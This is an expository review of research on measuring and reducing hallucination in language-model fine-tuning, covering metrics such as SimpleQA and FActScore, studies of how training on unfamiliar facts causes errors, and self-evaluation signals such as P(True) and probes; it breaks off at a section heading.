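# Self-evaluation, contrastive supervision and synthetic data filtering as ways to reduce hallucination in fine-tuning

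## What is a hallucination, and how is it counted?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers call its output a hallucination when it reads plausibly but is false, or when the model's source document does not support it. The term comes from psychology and is a poor fit, since a model perceives nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

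Developers can reduce hallucinations by letting a model search the web, by checking its output, or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can also increase hallucinations, and three methods aim to reduce them. In self-evaluation, a model estimates whether its own answers are correct, and developers train it on those estimates. Contrastive supervision shows the model wrong answers beside right ones so that it learns the difference. Synthetic data filtering removes bad examples from training material that a model or a program wrote. Researchers count hallucinations in several incompatible ways, and whether these methods work depends on which way they use.

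### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into two kinds, and most later work follows this division. A factuality hallucination is a false statement about the world. For example, a model asked about Thomas Edison's contributions credits him with the first practical telephone, which was Alexander Graham Bell's. A faithfulness hallucination is a statement that the document or other input does not support. In the survey's example, the source text puts the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary puts it in the mountain ranges of central Africa. The faithfulness category also includes ignored instructions and self-contradiction. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same division.

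A statement can be faithful to its source and still be false, as when a model accurately summarises a mistaken article. It can also be true but unsupported by the source. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but it is not in the reference text. Researchers who work on summarising and translation have an older pair of terms, "extrinsic" for additions that cannot be confirmed from the source and "intrinsic" for contradictions of it. The two vocabularies overlap but do not match, and Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, takes the overlap as a sign that the field has not settled its categories.

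Researchers also disagree about what should count as a hallucination. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to calling factual errors hallucinations. They want to compare a model's output with its training data and its input, not with the world. For example, if a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, it may answer Tokyo. The answer is wrong, because Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it agrees with the training data. Bang and colleagues call this a failure of factuality, not a hallucination, while Huang's definition makes it a factuality hallucination. They separate the two because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline when unsure prevents inventions but adds no knowledge, while an outdated model needs new information. The distinction is a good one, but it affects measurement less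 than one might expect, because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore check answers against Wikipedia, assuming that nearly every model trained on it.

### Counting short answers

Hallucinations are easiest to count in answers to short questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions that each have a single indisputable answer. A grading model marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" means an abstention, a reply that declines to commit to an answer, such as "I don't know". Hedging does not count as abstention. If a reply names the right footballer but adds that another man may have scored too, the grader marks it incorrect because it contradicts the reference answer.

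Papers calculate the hallucination rate in different ways. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 40 right, gets 40 wrong and abstains on 20. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the same research as the Kalai paper, divides the wrong answers by all the questions, which gives 40%. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does the same. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the company Artificial Analysis, divides them by the 60 questions the model did not answer correctly, which gives 67%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants, also counts only among the failures. These two rates are the most widely used, so a reader who sees "hallucination rate" in a headline needs to check which one it is. Bang and colleagues divide the wrong answers by the 80 questions the model attempted, which gives 50%.

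The table applies all three to the worked example and to two OpenAI models whose SimpleQA results appear in the company's article.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Worked example: 40 right, 20 abstained, 40 wrong | gpt-5-thinking-mini: 22 right, 52 abstained, 26 wrong | o4-mini: 24 right, 1 abstained, 75 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 40% | 26% | 75% |
| questions not answered correctly | 67% | 33% | 99% |
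| questions attempted | 50% | 54% | 76% |

o4-mini answers a slightly larger share of questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it is wrong almost three times as often. The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. The imaginary model has a higher hallucination rate than gpt-5-thinking-mini on the first two lines and a lower one on the last.

Dividing by the number of questions not answered correctly isolates what a model does when it lacks the answer, but it also produces large numbers that are easy to misread. Jackson and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4 answers 39% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 64%. That rate covers only the remaining 61% of questions, so Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of the whole test. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If the model in the worked example learned the answers to the 20 questions it had skipped, and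 changed in no other way, it would have 60 right and 40 wrong. Its rate over all questions would stay at 40%, but its rate over questions not answered correctly would climb from 67% to 100%.

Both rates should be read alongside the share of correct answers, because a model that always abstains gets a perfect score of zero on both. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models to describe people, places and other entities. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave an acceptable description 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%. The whole gap comes from Llama abstaining more. Most benchmarks would rank the two models as equals because they give no more credit for an abstention than for an error, which means that guessing can only improve a model's score. Some abstentions are undesirable, and *Do I Really Know?* (2026) separates those on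 questions the model could have answered from those on questions it could not.

A model would abstain at the right times if it could reliably estimate its chance of being correct. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. If a calibrated model assigns 75% confidence to a set of answers, 75% of them are right. Wei and colleagues measured calibration by asking models to state a percentage with each answer, and by asking a model the same question 100 times and using the frequency of its most common answer as its confidence. When measured by stated percentages, the confidence of the OpenAI models they tested in 2024 exceeded their accuracy. When measured by repeated answers, the confidence of o1-preview, the best calibrated of them, roughly matched its accuracy. Even perfect calibration may not help identify wrong answers. A model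 that is right 30% of the time and assigns 30% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

### Scoring a biography

Long answers need a different method, because a page of text usually mixes true and false claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed a method in *FActScore* that much later work builds on. They asked three systems of that time for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators broke each biography into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one checkable piece of information, and other annotators checked each claim against the English Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. The system's score, also called FActScore, is the average over all the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals.

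One sentence from a biography of the singer and actress Ylona Garcia shows the procedure. The model credited Garcia with appearances in several television shows and named three of them: *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera*, and *ASAP*, whose letters it spelled out as "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party". Annotators got eight atomic claims out of it:

- Wikipedia supports four: that Garcia has appeared in various shows, that she appeared in *ASAP*, what the letters stand for, and that *ASAP* is a television show.
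- It does not support two, namely her appearances in the other two programmes.
- The annotators set aside two more as irrelevant, that each of those programmes is a television show, because they only elaborate on the unsupported claims.

Irrelevant claims still count in the total, so the sentence scores four out of eight, or 50%. Among systems from early 2023, InstructGPT scored 42.5% across whole biographies, ChatGPT 58.3%, and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure.

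An unsupported claim may still be true. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three. The method also weighs all claims equally, so a wrong nationality lowers the score no more than a wrong middle name. It measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but never explains how she was restored to the line of succession after being excluded. Bang and colleagues therefore add a measure of recall, which compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32. An answer with ten claims, all of them supported, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 31%.

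Researchers who study long answers use two rates. The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. ChatGPT's biographies in the 2023 study contained about 35 claims each, so if every biography had exactly one hallucinated claim, the claim-level rate would have been about 3% and the answer-level rate 100%. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), which studies legal assistants that retrieve documents before answering, reports both rates. It also gives stricter versions that count only claims the reference contradicts and exclude those the reference doesn't mention.

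Checking by hand cost Min and colleagues about four dollars per biography, so they also built an automatic version. One model splits the text into claims, a search tool fetches passages from Wikipedia, and another model judges each claim true or false. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source descendant, also extracts claims and then validates them. For each of the three systems Min and colleagues tested, the best automatic judge came within two percentage points of the human score. But the best judge varied by system, and a good average can hide wrong individual verdicts. When ChatGPT was the judge, most of the mistakes were unsupported claims marked as supported. Such mistakes are tolerable when only comparing systems, but they are a bigger problem for a developer who intends to train on individual verdicts.

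### How a model is trained, and where the three tools act

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to better predict each next piece of text in an enormous collection. Most of its knowledge and many of its errors come from this stage. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce some false statements even if the training text contained none. A person's birthday, for example, can't be predicted from their name or career, so a model that has not retained the date has no pattern from which to infer it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

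A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it to imitate good answers to example prompts. These answers contain no mistakes that the model could learn to avoid. Developers can add such mistakes with preference pairs, in which a person or a program has marked one of two answers to the same prompt as better.

Developers can use such pairs in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is often a second model trained on preference pairs to predict which answer people would choose, but it can also be a program that checks facts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate scorer. It trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one with a formula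 that uses only the probabilities of the two answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, both reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO have reduced hallucinations such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

The Garcia biography shows where each of the three methods applies. In self-evaluation, the model estimates how likely each of the eight claims is to be true, or it writes the biography ten times and a program counts how often *Maalaala Mo Kaya* appears. If the estimates are low for the two doubtful appearances and high for *ASAP*, developers can train on them without checking Wikipedia. Contrastive supervision forms a preference pair from the biography and a version without the two doubtful claims, and DPO shifts probability from the original to the second version. Filtering happens before any training. If a developer planned to use the biography as an SFT example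 for another model, a filter would either discard it because of its 50% score or cut the two claims and keep the rest.

The tools can also be combined. A model's confidence in its own claims can be used to choose the better version in a pair or to decide which examples to filter out. All of the tools pass on errors from the model or source used to judge the claims. If Garcia did appear in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* but Wikipedia doesn't mention it, a developer who relies on Wikipedia will train the model to leave out something true.

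## Why can training on true facts make a model hallucinate more?

Fine-tuning a model only on true statements could still make it hallucinate more than it did before. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised this concern in a talk at Berkeley in 2023. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for producing the answer in each example, even when that answer is an unfamiliar fact, meaning a true one that the model did not pick up in pretraining. Such examples therefore train the model to state things it has no grounds for.

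### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Testing this idea requires a way to tell which facts a model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) built a method for this called SLiCK (sampling-based categorization of knowledge). They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023, and EntityQuestions, a set of short questions based on the Wikidata database. Each question asks for one fact about a subject, such as where a place is or who founded a company.

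The model answered each question in ten different prompts, each opening with four other questions of the same kind and their answers. For each prompt, it gave one greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next piece of text, and 16 randomly sampled answers. Each fact was then placed in one of four categories based on these 170 answers.

| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
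|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | no greedy answer is right, but some samples are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | no answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

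The Unknown label is reliable, since the model never answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, whatever Gekhman and colleagues trained it on. They had considered using invented facts, which no model can know, but teaching a model that Barack Obama was born in London, for example, would overwrite a fact instead of adding one.

They then fine-tuned the model for up to 50 passes on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share of Unknown ones. The test questions covered different subjects, so training could not supply their answers. If accuracy fell, the model had stopped giving correct answers that it could give before, and Gekhman and colleagues counted each lost answer as a hallucination. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of factuality hallucination because it leaves out wrong answers about facts the model never knew.

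The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference at that point, but they reduced accuracy with longer training. A model trained only on Unknown facts scored 37.5% at its peak and 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained only on MaybeKnown facts barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.2%.

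A simple linear formula fits these results closely:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of Known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. Learning an Unknown example therefore lowers accuracy slightly more than learning a Known one raises it.

The harm also spread to seven relations that were absent from training, where accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained relations. For example, training on unfamiliar questions about where places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to answer without grounds.

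Stopping early avoids most of the damage, but when a model is trained on many tasks at once, there may be no stopping point that is best for all of them. Filtering out the Unknown examples also works, provided the filter is not too strict. Training only on HighlyKnown facts gave a peak accuracy of 40.5%, three points below training on MaybeKnown facts, because the model got less practice at retrieving facts it only partly knew. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know". When half the training examples were Unknown, this reduced wrong answers at peak accuracy from 57% to about 22% of all test questions, but it also reduced correct answers from 43% to about 36%.

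These results all come from one model and one type of question. In a small test in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025), accuracy fell from 16.7% to 8.5% after factual fine-tuning. The larger studies below used several other models.

### What a model answers when it does not know

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied what determines the wrong answers a fine-tuned model gives. Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training examples. On a familiar question, the model can lower the loss by using a link between question and answer that it formed in pretraining. On an unfamiliar question it has no such link, but it can still lower the loss a little by predicting answers that are common among the unfamiliar examples.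 Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and expected the model to guess this way whenever it was later given an unfamiliar question.

They tested this on Llama-2 7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, using multiple-choice exam questions. In one training set, the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's predictions came to half B and half C, regardless of the correct answer. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly from A to D, the model's guesses were too.

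A second experiment used trivia questions. When trained only on correct answers, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, it abstained more often instead. Kang and colleagues then used the same number of "I don't know" examples but assigned them at random to familiar and unfamiliar questions. That model abstained equally often on both. Abstentions in the training data help only if they are paired with questions the model cannot answer, so a developer first has to identify those questions.

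Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward was +2 for a correct answer and −3 for either an error or an abstention, but it abstained when abstaining carried no penalty.

Reward models, the scorers that grade answers during reinforcement learning, also guess. A scorer whose training data gave high marks to claims it could not assess will later give high marks to invented ones. Kang and colleagues therefore compared a scorer trained on text from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with one trained on text from Llama-2 7B, the model it was built from. Llama's claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, and the second scorer learned to give unfamiliar claims low marks. In biographies, 47% of claims were true after SFT, 53% after reinforcement learning with the first scorer, and 64% with the second. For plots of books and films, the figures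 were 45%, 54% and 80%. The model trained with the second scorer wrote at least as many true facts as the SFT model, so the gain did not come from leaving true facts out.

### More accurate text, less accurate model

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on the output of a more factual teacher can make it hallucinate more. The pilot experiment used Llama-2 7B, with biographies of 500 people for training and the 183 people from Min and colleagues' study for testing. The pretrained model, prompted with examples, had a FActScore of 39.1. The same model scored 55.4 with a search tool that fetched relevant passages, so biographies written with search should have been better training material.

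| Training of Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| none (pretrained) | 39.1 | 22.0 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with search | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, higher FActScore preferred to lower | 41.6 | 20.7 |
| DPO with search-based biographies preferred to its own | 23.5 | 34.9 |

The gap is small between the two SFT models but very large between the two DPO models. Lin and colleagues suggest that the search-based text contained facts the model did not know, and that training pushed it to produce more such facts without the search tool. They did not measure which facts were unfamiliar, and the collapse under DPO may have other causes. Search-based biographies differ from those written from memory in style and content as well as accuracy, and DPO can reinforce any of these differences. The collapsed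 model wrote about 48 claims per biography, while the search-based system it was meant to resemble wrote about 34.

Lin and colleagues built their full method, also called FLAME, on the larger Llama-2 70B. It begins by asking a model whether an instruction needs a factual answer. A request for a brief history of coffee does, while a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. Training then has two stages:

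- **SFT.** The standard training set has 3,200 instructions with answers written by people. FLAME keeps the human answers for the non-factual instructions. For the factual ones it substitutes answers that the pretrained model wrote itself, after seeing five similar instructions with human answers.
- **DPO.** The fine-tuned model writes four answers to each of a further set of instructions and grades how well each follows the instruction, which yields ordinary preference pairs. For factual instructions, a separate scorer checks each answer's atomic claims against retrieved text. The most and least accurate answers form an additional pair, unless they differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

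FLAME raised the FActScore on biographies to 47.9, from 42.3 with standard training. Wrong claims per biography fell from 35.0 to 28.5, while correct ones rose from 24.6 to 25.9. The model remained about as helpful. A GPT-4-based judge rated its answers better than the standard model's 51.2% of the time on 805 general instructions.

Most of the improvement came from the SFT stage. Replacing the human answers to factual instructions raised the score from 42.3 to 46.3 with ordinary DPO afterwards, and the factuality pairs added the remaining 1.6 points. Training on factuality pairs without helpfulness pairs gave a score of 47.1, but the judge preferred the model's answers only 40.8% of the time.

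Besides unfamiliar facts, ordinary DPO also made the model less accurate. Its scorer favoured detailed answers, so training made biographies about a fifth longer and lowered the standard SFT model's FActScore from 44.7 to 42.3. The pretrained 70B model, prompted with five example biographies, scored 53.1, higher than any fine-tuned model. But it made only about 29 claims per biography, compared with FLAME's 54, so part of its lead comes from FActScore favouring short answers.

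### Forgetting facts that the model knew

Two years after the PaLM study, Gekhman and new colleagues described the damage as forgetting in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan et al., 2026). They mainly used Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. They sorted the facts in EntityQuestions with SLiCK and made three groups. The model trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown facts, which taught it the question format, and 8,000 Unknown facts, which it had to memorise. They kept a third group, also HighlyKnown, out of training to measure forgetting.

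Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% within the first two passes, then fell to 78% as the model memorised the new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left the Unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed near 96%. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts, which the 1.5B model only half knew, fell further, from about 64% to 43%.

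Kaplan and colleagues then tried to prevent the loss by training only one type of layer and freezing the rest. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between parts of the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold much of the model's factual knowledge. The researchers also tried self-distillation, which trains the model to keep its outputs close to those of an earlier copy.

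| What they trained | New facts learned | Held-out facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| all layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| all layers, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| all layers, on known facts only | none offered | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. This suits a developer who wants to teach a format or a tone. For the larger models, Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training further, to a single component of the attention layers.

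Self-distillation allows the model to learn new facts. The model first trains on known facts for one pass, and the researchers save a frozen copy as the teacher. Training then continues on known and Unknown facts together, with an extra term in the loss:

loss = L(task) + λ × L(distill)

L(task) is the usual penalty for failing to predict the training answer. L(distill) is τ² × KL(teacher ‖ student), averaged over all word positions. KL divergence is zero when the teacher and student assign the same probabilities to every next word, and grows as the student's probabilities move away from the teacher's. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the comparison concentrates on the most likely words. With λ = 1 and τ = 0.5, accuracy on held-out facts fell only about 2 points from its peak.

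Methods that directly limit changes to the parameters, including LoRA, a popular technique that trains a small set of added parameters, did much worse. None kept more than 84% of the held-out facts. Preserving the teacher's ranking of plausible answers seems to be what matters. In a separate experiment with invented places, comparing only the teacher's 76 most likely words worked as well as comparing the whole vocabulary, while comparing 76 random words had no effect.

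Lists of isolated facts are unusual training material, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. A larger model picked out the facts in these examples and wrote questions about them. This yielded 229 held-out questions on facts the small model knew well. Accuracy on these questions peaked at 86.9%. It ended 7.4 points below that peak with standard SFT, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. A judge model preferred the standard SFT model's answers to reference answers 50.5% of the time, compared with 52.3% for self-distillation and 47.2% for attention-only training.

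This supports the method less strongly than the controlled experiment does. The 7.4-point drop amounts to about 17 questions, and the judge's scores for the same model varied by a point or two between runs. Standard SFT also peaked at 86.9% after its third pass, and neither remedy ended above that. A developer who stopped training then would have lost no facts, although the model might have followed instructions less well than after the fourth pass.

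### Habit, capacity or interference?

There are three main explanations for the damage. Schulman suggested that the model learns a habit of answering whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. Another possibility is that new facts push out old ones as the model's limited capacity fills up. Kaplan and colleagues favour interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs old facts that the model represents in a similar way.

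To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the 1.5B model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the countries and the training procedure were the same for both. If the cause were a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should do similar harm. If the cause were limited capacity, harm should grow with the number of facts, regardless of the type of name.

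The model learned all the invented facts, whether the places had name-like labels or random identifiers. Training on a million places with name-like labels lowered accuracy on held-out real places by 39 points, while a million with random identifiers lowered it by about 4. With 10,000 places, Kaplan and colleagues also tested names with one or two fragments replaced by random ones. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 for names with two random fragments, 7.2 for names with one, and 10.3 for fully name-like labels. The drop was larger for the kinds of label whose internal representations in the model were closer to those of real cities before any fine-tuning.

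A simplified mathematical model of memory shows why similarity would matter. It treats each stored fact as a link from a key, the list of numbers that represents the subject inside the network, to an answer. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score for "Greece" when the question is about Milan by

η × a × ⟨k(Bergadena), k(Milan)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The factor a depends only on the answers, and the last term measures the overlap between the two keys. If the keys barely overlap, learning the new fact has little effect on the answer for Milan. Over many new facts, the risk of forgetting grows with the number of facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with Milan. The model forgets Milan's country when the disturbance exceeds the lead that "Italy" had over its closest competitor. Half-known facts presumably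 start with a smaller lead, which would explain why the model forgets them more often. The formula predicts which facts are at greater risk, but not how many the model will forget.

The experiment is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, at least for a model of this size learning up to a million facts, but weaker evidence against the habit explanation. A random identifier looks nothing like a real place name, so the model could learn to guess about places with realistic names and treat identifiers as a separate case. The graded names make this less likely, but a habit could also weaken gradually as names look less real.

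Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also found signs of interference. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned them on new people. The models lost much of their knowledge of the original people within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped only partly. Attention patterns, which show which parts of the text the model uses, hardly changed, and a toy network with no attention layers behaved similarly. Zucchet and colleagues concluded that the damage was mainly in the feed-forward layers, which fits Kaplan's freezing results.

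Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about attention in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They found that as a model's accuracy on facts about people declined, it paid less attention to the person's name. They first taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B about invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. In fine-tuning, they replaced the known facts of one type, such as birth years, with unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on that type fell by more than half, for example from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years, while accuracy on the other types fell only a little. Keeping some known birth years in the training set made the drop much smaller.

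The harm spread more through shared wording than through shared meaning. When Dang and colleagues trained the model on unfamiliar facts in reasoning questions, accuracy fell by about 17 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by about 7 points on questions with the same meaning in different words.

These results look more like a learned habit than forgetting. A model trained only on unfamiliar birth years can lower its loss by giving a plausible year in answer to any birth-year question, without using the person's name. This is the blind guess Kang describes, limited to one form of question.

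A remedy that Dang and colleagues call KnownPatch supports the same conclusion. They trained a model on unfamiliar facts, then on a smaller batch of known ones, which made up 20% of the data. Accuracy on the test questions returned almost to the level of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in random order worked less well. The final batch did not include the people in the test, so it could not have retaught their birth years. The model must have kept those facts and lost only the ability to retrieve them.

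The studies may disagree partly because they trained for different lengths of time. Dang and colleagues normally trained for three passes over the data, but their model needed about twenty to memorise most of the new facts. Kaplan's model lost old facts as it memorised new ones. A habit of guessing may therefore cause more of the hallucination early in training, especially when the training data contains no known facts of the same kind, and interference may cause more of it once the model has memorised the new facts. Nobody has yet tested both explanations in a single experiment, and the evidence on mechanisms comes mostly from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

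## Can a model tell which of its own answers are wrong?

SLiCK can identify the questions a model cannot answer, but only if a developer already has the correct answers. Self-evaluation is meant to work without them. It uses a signal from the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to words, to estimate whether an answer is correct.

Researchers grade these estimates with two numbers. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, its calibration error is 0.30. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A model that gives every answer the same confidence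 can have a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5. Poor calibration is usually easier to fix because a developer can rescale the confidence afterwards, while rescaling can't separate answers that all received the same score.

### Four ways to read confidence

The most direct way to find out is to ask the model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models answer a question, then put the question and answer into a new prompt that asked whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model gives to "(A)" is called P(True). Computing it takes one more pass through the model, but the developer needs access to the probabilities, which some commercial services hide.

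Without worked examples in the prompt, the P(True) of the largest model in the study (52 billion parameters) stayed close to 50% for most answers and was poorly calibrated. Twenty examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and mathematics than for short answers. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than the average answer, and this advantage grew with the size of the model.

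Models also tend to overrate their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. They showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own earlier reply and once as part of the user's message. P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct, was on average 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence by moving the answer into the user's message before asking the model whether it is correct.

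A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or to pick a phrase from "very low" to "very high". This takes a few words of output and works with any chatbot, but it is less reliable than reading a probability. In the chat versions of the six models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration errors of 0.41 to 0.71 for percentages, and each model did better with P(True). The bias towards a model's own answers was also larger, at 18 points for percentages and 27 for phrases. The calibration errors are larger than a user would normally see, because the models had to rate all four options of every question, including the three wrong ones.

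Confidence can also be measured by how often a model's repeated answers agree, which requires neither probabilities nor a statement from the model. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) generate ten answers to a question with some randomness. A second, smaller model then groups answers that imply each other, so "Hartford" and "the capital is Hartford" count as the same answer. The confidence in an answer is the share of the ten that fall in its group, so if seven are Hartford, the confidence in Hartford is 70%.

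This requires generating ten answers instead of one, plus up to 45 comparisons between pairs. The confidence score also depends on the amount of randomness in sampling. With none, all ten answers are identical and the confidence is always 100%. The method fails more seriously when a model keeps making the same mistake. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each of a set of trivia questions and sorted the errors by how the answers varied. For some questions, at least half of the samples gave the same wrong answer, and in some of these cases the right answer never appeared. Measuring confidence by agreement would give such an error a score of 50% or more.

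The fourth way is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while processing text. To build one, a developer has the model answer questions with known answers, marks each reply as right or wrong, and records the activations from one layer at one position in the text. The classifier learns a weight for each number and uses the weighted sum to estimate the probability that a reply is correct. A trained probe adds almost no computation, but the method requires graded answers and access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

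How well a probe works depends heavily on which part of the text it uses. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and earlier probes usually used the last one. Orgad and colleagues instead used the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut. The table gives AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2023, on trivia, on working out whom a pronoun refers to, and on mathematics.

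| Signal | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Lowest token probability within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the answer's own tokens | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

P(True) was no better than guessing on two of the three tasks, so Kadavath's results with a much larger model do not hold for every small model. But the probes had an advantage because Orgad and colleagues trained each one on graded answers from the same task, while the first two signals used no training.

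Later comparisons disagree about whether probes are the best choice. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes beat methods based on repeated samples, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On another test they reached at least 0.997, but a score so close to perfect may mean that the right and wrong answers differed in style as well as in truth. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes did worse than the confidence in a model's output probabilities in every model above 410 million parameters. Unlike the other three signals, though, a probe can estimate the risk of an error before the model has written any of its answer, so a system could look up a source first.

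### Training the judgement

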